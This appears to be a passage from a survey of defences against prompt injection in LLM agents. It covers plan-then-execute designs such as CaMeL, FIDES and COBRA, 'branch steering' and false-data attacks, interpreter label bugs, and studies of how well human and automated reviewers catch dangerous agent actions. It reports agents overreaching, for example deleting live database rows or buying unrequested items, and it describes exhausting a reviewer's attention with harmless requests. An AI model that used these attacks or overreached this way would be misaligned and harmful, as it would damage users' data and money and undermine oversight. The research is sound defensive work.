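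FIDES tracks secrets as they pass from one value to another, but not what an observer could infer from the order of tool calls. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would in effect forbid the agent from writing anything public after calling a tool that may read something secret.

### How many tasks are lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They compared FIDES with a basic agent, which reads all results directly. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking.

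| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES without policies. With policies on, no attacks succeeded against either. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the basic agent completed 84% without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES with policies completed 50%. The model also confused variable names and opened variables it did not need. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

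The figures for CaMeL come from two groups that reran it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of them using GPT-5.2 and 71% using the model MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends about 27 points each way. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran all four groups of AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.2. An undefended agent completed 86.5% of them, and CaMeL completed 36.5% in its strict mode, which also tracks influence through conditions. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o, so a better planner evidently does not recover most of what strict policies rule out.

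Much of the loss depends on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls completes it whatever the data turn out to be. If $A(d)$ is the set of sequences that complete the task when the data are $d$, the condition is

$$\bigcap_{d} A(d) \neq \varnothing$$

They found that 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks fail this test, compared with 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it contains. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, because otherwise the file's author would choose the agent's actions.

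*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tests a different design, in which policies apply to the programs that agents write, and reports a similar tradeoff. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which any part of the agent that reads an injected instruction carries it out. The policies stopped all 735 attacks, but the agent completed only 42% to 48% of the user's tasks while under attack, depending on the model.

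Kolluri and colleagues, many of whom also worked on FIDES, object to the way researchers count these losses. Tests of protected agents count a blocked action as a failure, while the unprotected agents in the comparison act without asking anyone. In practice, many products ask a person for approval before each consequential action. When Kolluri and colleagues counted only tasks that needed no approval, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24% and FIDES completed 50%. Their new planner, Prudentia, completed 59% because it takes the policies into account when planning.

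Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document before reading it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user makes one decision instead of approving ten separate actions, but that decision also covers any item an attacker has added to the list.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

AgentDojo's banking tests pair each user task with nine attacks, which gives 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues sorted the pairs by what the attack needs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that the planner would never write for the user's task, such as a payment during a task that only summarises transactions. Planning first should defeat these attacks. In the other 47, the plan may already contain a suitable call, so the outcome depends on the data flow.

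Even with its policies off, CaMeL resisted nearly all the attacks of both kinds, but those attacks were injected instructions. Choi and colleagues instead tested attacks that plant false data, formatted so that the model takes it for a trusted record. The agent continues with the user's task but uses the attacker's values. With GPT-5.2, these attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent, 40.7% against a plan-then-execute system and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same undefended agent, although they were not adapted to their target.

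Policies protect the data only if the interpreter tracks the labels correctly. CaMeL's normal policies still let through 23.1% of the false-data attacks, while strict mode let through none. Choi and colleagues traced the failures to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from values the quarantined model extracted from tool results. Garby and colleagues found another bug, in which an untrusted value became trusted when a program inserted it into a longer string, as programs that write emails routinely do.

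CaMeL also does not fully fit the assumption that plans never change in response to outside content. If a program fails, the planner receives the error and tries again. CaMeL censors the error messages, but Garby and colleagues note that this carries no formal guarantee, because the retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists side channels, such as the time a step takes, among the system's gaps.

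To rule out such bugs, Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter with a machine-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. Their agent, Randori, first runs its program on artificial data, where errors cannot contain outside content, and then on the real accounts. Its planner can also declare in advance that a sensitive action may use a certain piece of outside data. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models.

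Both successes came from the same case, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had let the file determine the payment, as the user wanted. The proof covers how labels are tracked, but not whether such permissions are wise. Another banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents, so the attacker didn't need to add a call to the plan.

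Garby and colleagues point out that tests of four independently built systems left mostly the same few cases unresolved. A label can show that a payment instruction came from a file that outsiders can edit, but not whether the bill is genuine. The builder can either block all payments that depend on such a file or allow them and have someone check the bills.

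## Letting the plan respond to what the agent finds

If a plan is written before the agent reads any outside content, that content cannot add steps to it, but the plan also contains only the steps the planner could foresee. The invoice plan fails if someone has renamed the email folder or moved the ledger to another program. A builder can prepare for surprises by writing alternatives into the plan or by letting the model revise the plan during the run. Either way, outside content gains some influence over what the agent does next.

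### Why many tasks cannot be planned blind

An agent's next step often depends on the result of the last one. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe an agent that must fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The planner writes a call to the address it knows, but the service has retired that address and returns an error. An ordinary agent would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call until it gives up. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each fix changes the next failure.

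An agent that operates a computer through its screen has this problem at its first step. A request to find the monthly weather forecast for Manchester gives the planner no information about whether a browser is open, which page it shows or whether a cookie notice covers the page.

In other tasks, some of the instructions are in the outside content. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most instructions an agent finds on websites are harmless and useful, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. An agent that ignores them all cannot finish the purchase.

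*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks in which untrusted content must determine a consequential action as the deepest open problem for defences that separate planning from reading. Its example is a request to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. FIDES can handle this request with a yes-or-no question because the planner knows in advance what to do after either answer. A yes-or-no question is not enough if the email instead contains a procedure the planner has never seen.

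### Writing the branches beforehand

The observe, verify and act plans described earlier contain all their branches from the start. Foerster and colleagues, who published the method in January 2026, call this single-shot planning. They built their version, NOVA, on CaMeL.

One test task reads only "Browse the natural products database." OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a plan that first has a second model describe the screen. The plan then compares the description with three predictions: a website is open, the desktop is showing, or the browser is on an empty search page. Each prediction has its own block of steps. If a website is open, the agent looks for the site's own search box and, if the results look irrelevant, searches the wider web. If the desktop is showing, it looks for a browser icon and falls back on the system's application launcher. A final block runs if none of the predictions matches.

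For branch $j$, let $h_j$ be the prediction in the plan, $o_j(x)$ the description of the screen when the outside content is $x$, and $v$ the comparison. Then

$$b_j = v(o_j(x),\, h_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the verdict that selects the branch. Outside content can change the verdicts but cannot add a call, so control-flow integrity still holds. It rules out less in practice, because the program now contains many more calls.

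| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer use, general prompt | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's reading of outside content | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. Many of these are routines that almost every task needs, such as dismissing a cookie notice or recovering from a failed click. Foerster and colleagues put advice on these routines into the planner's standing instructions, so the planner only has to work out what is specific to the task.

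### How many tasks the branching plans complete

The best-known result is that NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier agent's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The researchers first ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an unprotected agent with at most 15 steps per task, and it completed 109 of the 339 tasks that software can score. They then gave those 109 tasks to the protected agent, which used GPT-5 as planner and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the screen. It completed 62 (56.9%) in the best of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) in one attempt. Both models date from 2025.

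The best-of-five figure assumes there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. It also applies better to tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as changing a font, than to payments or emails.

A second result, an improvement of up to 19% for the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, also compares unequal numbers of attempts. The model completed 60 of the 339 tasks alone in one attempt. When GPT-5 planned for it, the model completed 77 in up to three attempts and 51 in one.

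The choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of model reading the screen. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had completed alone, three different screen-reading models each completed between 39 and 41 within five attempts. On a set of 17 tasks run with different planners, the number completed ranged from 4 with DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 to 12 with GPT-5. Better planners should therefore complete more tasks without any change to the security design.

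The branching itself also made a large difference. With a general prompt and no verification step, the protected agent completed 11 of the 60 tasks in three attempts, compared with 35 under NOVA.

Planning once keeps model fees fairly low. On the 17 tasks, CaMeL with NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The researchers also built a step-by-step variant on FIDES, which calls the planner again for each action and sends it the whole history. That variant used 29.6 times as many tokens, and its model fees were $76.07, compared with $5.40 for the single plan. It completed about as many tasks within five attempts, 40 of 60 compared with 39.

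### Branch steering

Anyone who controls part of what the agent sees can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks in which false observations lead the agent down a branch that the fixed plan contains but the user would not have wanted. In one of their demonstrations, the agent mistakes an advertisement for a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and arrives at a website the attacker chose, even though the attacker has added no step to the plan and given the agent no instruction.

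CaMeL's policies help much less here than they do with ordinary tools. A call to `send_email` includes a recipient that software can check, but a click has only a position on the screen. The same click might close a notice, delete a file or confirm a transfer, and nothing in the call distinguishes these actions.

Without useful policies, Foerster and colleagues tried redundancy, a second check on what the first model reported. One check compared the report with the page's underlying structure. The other had a model from a different company examine the screenshot. They used a different form of the false cookie notice to test each check and ran each test ten times. The structural check flagged six of the ten attacks and the screenshot check flagged five. They also ran 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and the structural check raised false alarms on four tasks and the screenshot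 check on three. A separate attack with an altered image got past both checks even when the researchers accepted many false alarms for more security.

The damage still depends on what the plan contains:

| Attacker's aim | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to another website | One false reading in a common routine, such as dismissing a cookie notice |
| Make the task fail | One false reading that leads to a dead end |
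| Divert a payment | A plan that already makes a payment, and at least two false readings that agree with each other |
| Steal data | A plan that both reads and sends data, and control over both steps |
| Add an action the plan lacks | Impossible |

Foerster and colleagues think that, outside narrow uses, few plans both read and send data. The invoice plan does both. Its recipient comes from the company's own settings, though, so a false reading could change what the agent sends but not who receives it.

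### How branches multiply the possible paths

Suppose the invoice plan now has three conditions:

```
if invoice_missing:    rows = rows + search_archive()
if totals_differ:      report = every_invoice(rows)
else:                  report = totals_by_supplier(rows)
if deadline_is_today:  send_email(to=AUDITOR, attachment=report)
else:                  save_for_user(report)
```

Each condition can turn out two ways whatever the others do, so the plan allows $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths. In general, $n$ independent two-way branches allow up to

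$$N = 2^n$$

paths through a plan.

Each of the three conditions is sensible by itself. A missing invoice may be in the archive, a list of every invoice helps the user find a discrepancy, and sending the report on the last day avoids a late filing. But if the totals differ on the day of the deadline, the auditor receives every invoice, although the rule allows "summary totals only". Two of the eight paths end this way, one with the archive search and one without. A supplier who doesn't know the plan exists can cause this by sending a wrong amount on the day of the deadline.

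Some branches depend on others. If the software tests each condition only when the previous one was false, as in a list of fallbacks, $n$ conditions allow only $n + 1$ paths. A plan with 40 branches, about the NOVA average, would have 41 paths if every branch worked this way and roughly 1.1 trillion if all were independent. Real plans lie between these extremes, and loops add more paths.

Whoever approves a branching plan therefore approves every path it could take, though only one will run. Reading the conditions one at a time does not reveal the bad combination in the invoice plan. Limiting the email step to sending one total per supplier would prevent the full list from going out, whichever path runs.

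### COBRA: limits for each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, co-authored by Foerster and published in October 2026, presents COBRA, a five-stage system that builds such limits into the plan.

1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. The description of a website, called a sitemap, lists the operations the site offers and the fields that each request carries.
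2. The planner writes a branching program. If the request lacks a value that matters for security and the plan has no authorised source for it, COBRA asks the user before the run begins.
3. In a second call, the planner attaches limits to every branch. They cover the sites and tools the agent may use there and the values it may send.
4. During the run, a quarantined model reads the screen and returns each value in a declared format, such as a number for a price. Ordinary software uses the value to choose a branch.
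5. Two proxies, programs between the agent and the outside world, check every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. When the agent leaves a branch, the permissions for that branch lapse.

COBRA checks the request that a click triggers, so it does not have to interpret the click. If a branch permits a request with $40 in the price field, the proxy blocks one with $80, whatever the page displayed.

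The researchers wrote their own test, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. No attack succeeded against COBRA. On the 74 cases that other agents could also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a branching agent without COBRA's limits. COBRA completed 97% of the harmless tasks that the branching agent completed, and it blocked a legitimate action in 4 of 138 harmless runs.

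The test counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force, so it would miss an attack that does harm within limits the planner set too loosely. The attackers also could not see the plan or adapt to it, whereas Foerster and colleagues had assumed in their earlier work that an attacker could roughly predict the plan.

The results on an outside benchmark, WASP, show how much COBRA relies on sitemaps. WASP places injected instructions on copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit. Without sitemaps, COBRA can limit which sites the agent contacts but not what it does on them. It blocked all five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that stayed on the same site succeeded. In one of the 14, the user wanted to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injected text made the agent add an access key to a code project. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked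 all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post, which the proxies cannot check.

Websites rarely publish such sitemaps. The researchers wrote a tool that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. Someone still has to check each draft and keep it up to date.

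Some effects never reach the proxies in a form they can check. For instance, a checkout request may list the items but not the price. A compromised server can accept a legitimate call and do something harmful with it, as in 13 of the 1,223 cases in MCPTox, another benchmark. Desktop programs can write files or send mail without using either proxy.

### Where blind planning costs the most

The researchers also ran COBRA on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each. In the table, the ordinary agent uses only the screen-reading model and observes the screen before every action.

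| Screen-reading model | COBRA's planner | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | GPT-5 | 23.8% | 32.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |

In the first three rows, COBRA makes the agent plan blind but also gives a small model help from a much stronger one, and the benefit of that help shrinks as the screen-reading model gets larger. With OpenCUA-32B the gain is only 2.5 points, and COBRA completes fewer browser, spreadsheet and email tasks than the ordinary agent. The last two rows use the same model on both sides, so they give a better measure of how much blind planning lowers the score, which is about 17 points for Kimi K2.5 and 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.

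The effect varies widely between programs. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 74% to 30% on spreadsheet tasks, but rose from 61% to 78% on tasks in the code editor VS Code and from 35% to 62% in the image editor GIMP.

With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA completed 78 of the 361 tasks on the first attempt. This rose to 105 when the planner wrote five plans and merged them into one. The merged plan completes more tasks because it keeps the alternatives from all five, which gives the agent more paths.

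None of the websites in these 361 tasks had an approved sitemap, so the completion rates come from the weaker configuration, in which every same-site attack in WASP succeeded.

### Do tasks really need live observation?

Foerster and colleagues argue that many computer tasks depend less on live observation than people suppose. Although a screen can vary endlessly, the agent is usually in one of a few predictable situations at any given step. As evidence, they cite a rise from 11 to 35 completed tasks after they changed only how the planner wrote its plans. With 20 attempts, the version using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the screen reached a success rate of nearly 73%. On this view, with a better planner, many tasks that seem to need live observation can be done without it.

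The tasks Foerster and colleagues chose favour their argument, because the 57% figure covers only the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent had already finished within 15 steps. They cite a published OSWorld result of 58.1% for the same model with up to 50 steps, compared with 37.7% in their own run. Tasks that take a long search to solve are therefore largely missing from the comparison.

AgentDojo is also a weak test of the claim because, by Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan during the run. Costa and colleagues count many more tasks as data-dependent because they include tasks that a branch or a loop would cover.

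Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that require replanning. To finish each task, the agent must also follow at least one helpful instruction in outside content. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | No protection | CaMeL | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 36.7% |
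| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 11.7% |

DRIFT starts from a plan based on the user's request and has a model decide whether to accept each departure from it. Standard attacks that did not adapt to the defence succeeded 0.8% to 5.9% of the time with DRIFT, depending on the model, compared with 11.9% to 37.8% without protection.

CaMeL's zero scores need to be read with some care. Li and colleagues selected tasks that a fixed plan should fail, and three of the researchers also worked on DRIFT. The team ran CaMeL without NOVA's branches and with models that are now old. Their result shows that such tasks exist and that ordinary agents can do about half of them, but not how common such tasks are in real work.

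The argument of Foerster and colleagues holds up well for routine uncertainty, such as whether a browser is open or a notice covers the page. A planner can list those situations, and the VS Code and GIMP results suggest that doing so can even help. The argument fails for tasks where the agent has to learn what to do from the content. The losses of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 under COBRA suggest that this group of tasks is not small, although some of those failures may come from poor plans that a better planner would avoid.

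### Replanning during the run

For the remaining tasks, the builder can let the planner see what the agent has found and write a new plan. If $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the results so far, the next plan is

$$p_{k+1} = \pi(r,\, x_1, \dots, x_k)$$

The original guarantee held because the planner never received outside content, but now it does. The software still runs only calls that appear in the current plan, but an instruction hidden in $x_3$ can add a new call to $p_4$. If the planner writes a new plan after every observation and the software carries out only the first step, the system is again an open-ended agent. The remaining protection comes from the model's resistance to injections and from limits that the model cannot change.

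A builder can find a middle ground between a fixed plan and free replanning by controlling how much information the planner gets. In the step-by-step variant of NOVA, the planner receives the verdicts on its predictions but not the text behind them, and a verdict cannot carry an instruction. Many verdicts together could still reveal everything about a page, so Foerster and colleagues capped each run at 15 actions on the screen and 70 calls in all, with at most five uses of any one result.

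Xiang and colleagues consider replanning necessary for general-purpose agents and add that permissions must change along with the plan. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a service crashes. The agent discovers that the crash happens only on the live system and that the evidence is in a log file outside the project. Nobody could have listed that file beforehand. Fixed rules can also be too strict and too loose at once. A rule that the payee must come from the user stops the agent from paying a bill the user received by email, because the payee is named only in the email. The same rule doesn't limit the amount, so if the user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers, a web page with a false price can make it pay too much.

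It is hard to tell a legitimate change of plan from one that an attacker caused. *ActGuard* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of existing defences that try to trace an action back to injected text. Xiang and colleagues propose that a separate model judge each change by reading only a structured record, such as a proposal to replace the retired billing address with a new one, and none of the outside content. They also suggest that a model write a small checking program for each result. For a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignore the surrounding text.

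Xiang and colleagues made these proposals in a position paper and did not test them. They accept that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim to stop simple attacks and make the rest harder to carry out. Outside content can still influence the structured record, since the new billing address in it came from something the agent read.

Such a judge would fail on one of Xiang and colleagues' examples. A developer asks a coding agent to investigate a bug report, and the report says to download and run a script that reproduces the bug. Running the script is clearly relevant to the task, but it may also give whoever wrote the report control of the machine. A record of the proposed step looks the same whether the script is harmless or malicious, so Xiang and colleagues leave the decision to a person or to the organisation's policy.

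## How often a reviewer stops a harmful action

Fixed plans and capability limits leave some decisions to a human reviewer, such as whether a coding agent should run a script that came with a bug report. An approval step protects the user only if the reviewer refuses harmful requests, and the share they refuse is called the catch rate. Researchers have measured human catch rates from 5% to 76%, and differences between the tests probably account for much of that range.

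### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. As usual, the agent asked for permission before running commands. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

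The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The table shows how their decisions overlap. The figures 137 and 110 follow from Anthropic's other numbers by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
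| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. If they had checked everything it let through, the testers and the reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the reviewer stopped alone.

Human reviewers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because the people who reach a fiftieth prompt may be the ones who click fastest.

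Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers were not working in their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The published results also omit how often the testers refused safe commands. With 1,053 people, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so these doubts about the setting matter more than the sample size.

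### How the automated reviewer decides

When the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code runs routine tool calls, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the reviewer, a model called the classifier. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

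The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the requests that the first flagged and can release them, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
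| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful call missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful call missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the change's history on the server.

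An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. If the invoice assistant asks to send the auditor a file of individual invoices, the user can remember promising only totals. Anthropic acknowledges that its reviewer may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

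When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A wrongly blocked call therefore usually leads to one extra attempt rather than a failed job.

### What users approve in their own projects

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

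The approval rate alone does not show how often reviewers stop harmful actions. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. The 97% approval rate is worrying only because tests show that people also approve most dangerous commands.

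Many users let an agent act without approving each action, at least in some sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Part of the rise may come from the product's default setting, since new users start with manual approval and need time to discover the alternative.

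The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two user messages. Anthropic suggests that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving each action, and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Harder tasks may also require more interruptions.

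Monitoring suits work that users can undo. If someone sees an invoice assistant email the wrong file to an auditor, the file has already been sent, and they can only stop later emails.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

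This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with paid testers. Users chose their own mode, so the people and tasks may have differed, and the sample covered only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Comparing only flagged sessions could also produce a gap even if both modes were equally safe. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 sessions contain serious harm in either mode, and the safety systems flag all 10. If they flag 160 of every 1,000 sessions under manual approval but 417 under automated review, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be about 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic's figures do not rule this out. The grades also came from a model and may be wrong about what users wanted.

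### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often it recurs. Permission prompts look much alike, and approving them has nearly always been fine, so approving becomes routine. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) cites Mackworth's finding that people become less alert during long periods of monitoring, and the "cry-wolf" effect, in which repeated false alarms weaken the response to a real one.

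Research on computer warnings found similar behaviour. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resembled familiar ones. It also cites 2013 work by Akhawe and Felt, which found that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

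Habituation may explain why the share of dangerous commands that people caught in Anthropic's test fell from 17% to 5%, but it cannot easily explain why they missed 83% early in a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, can affect how people respond to even the first prompt. A user who has delegated a job to an agent already expects its requests to serve that job. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. The researchers did not tell them to look for attacks, and only 8.6% noticed one, although 75.3% felt confident that they could recognise risks from AI.

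In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs visibly failed a check, while others had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily found the faults behind visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt highly confident. A harmful permission request is more like a hidden defect, because nothing has failed yet when the user reads it.

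*Looks Fine to Me* also relates these results to older research on automation. Bainbridge described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors and deprives them of the practice they need to take over when the system fails. Later researchers found that people can become less watchful when automation is reliable. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking an agent's work at first, then handing the task over once the agent seemed to be doing well.

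Field data show a similar trend, though its cause is less certain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in those projects did not rise over the same months.

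Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. Their strongest evidence against better code as the explanation is that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas improvements to the agents should follow the date. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so experience and date are hard to separate. Salerno and colleagues also caution against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what a user wants, since fatigue can produce them.

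If attention runs out, asking more questions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer whose reliability $r$ depends on the number of requests $\ell$ already reviewed:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first $C$ requests, then gets worse with each further request until the catch rate reaches 20%. With $C = 25$, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. An attacker could use up the reviewer's attention with harmless requests before making a malicious one.

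Turan tested no human reviewers, and the result depends on the assumed curve for the reviewer's catch rate. The simulated reviewer is also far better than the people in Anthropic's test. Even when exhausted, it catches 20% of dangerous actions, while the testers caught 17% early in a session. Anthropic's results support the assumption that the catch rate declines, but not the rate the simulation starts from.

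### Approving every action or setting rules beforehand

A user could avoid some approval prompts by setting standing rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this with approving every action and with automated review. In the preregistered study, 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar work and travel.

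The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing the trip publicly. People in the standing-rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

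| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The 53.9% is the catch rate of the participants, who made every block in this group. Before the study, Yan had a model decide whether to allow each action or refer it to the participant. The model referred ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. If it had blocked those ten instead, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride.

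Standing rules did worst mainly because they left most decisions to the participants. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 to the participants, who refused 66 and approved 133, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

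Firm rules were difficult to set because one category could include both overreach and legitimate actions. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked nothing legitimate, since every attempt in the simulation was overreach. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, perhaps because they could not know what requests would come.

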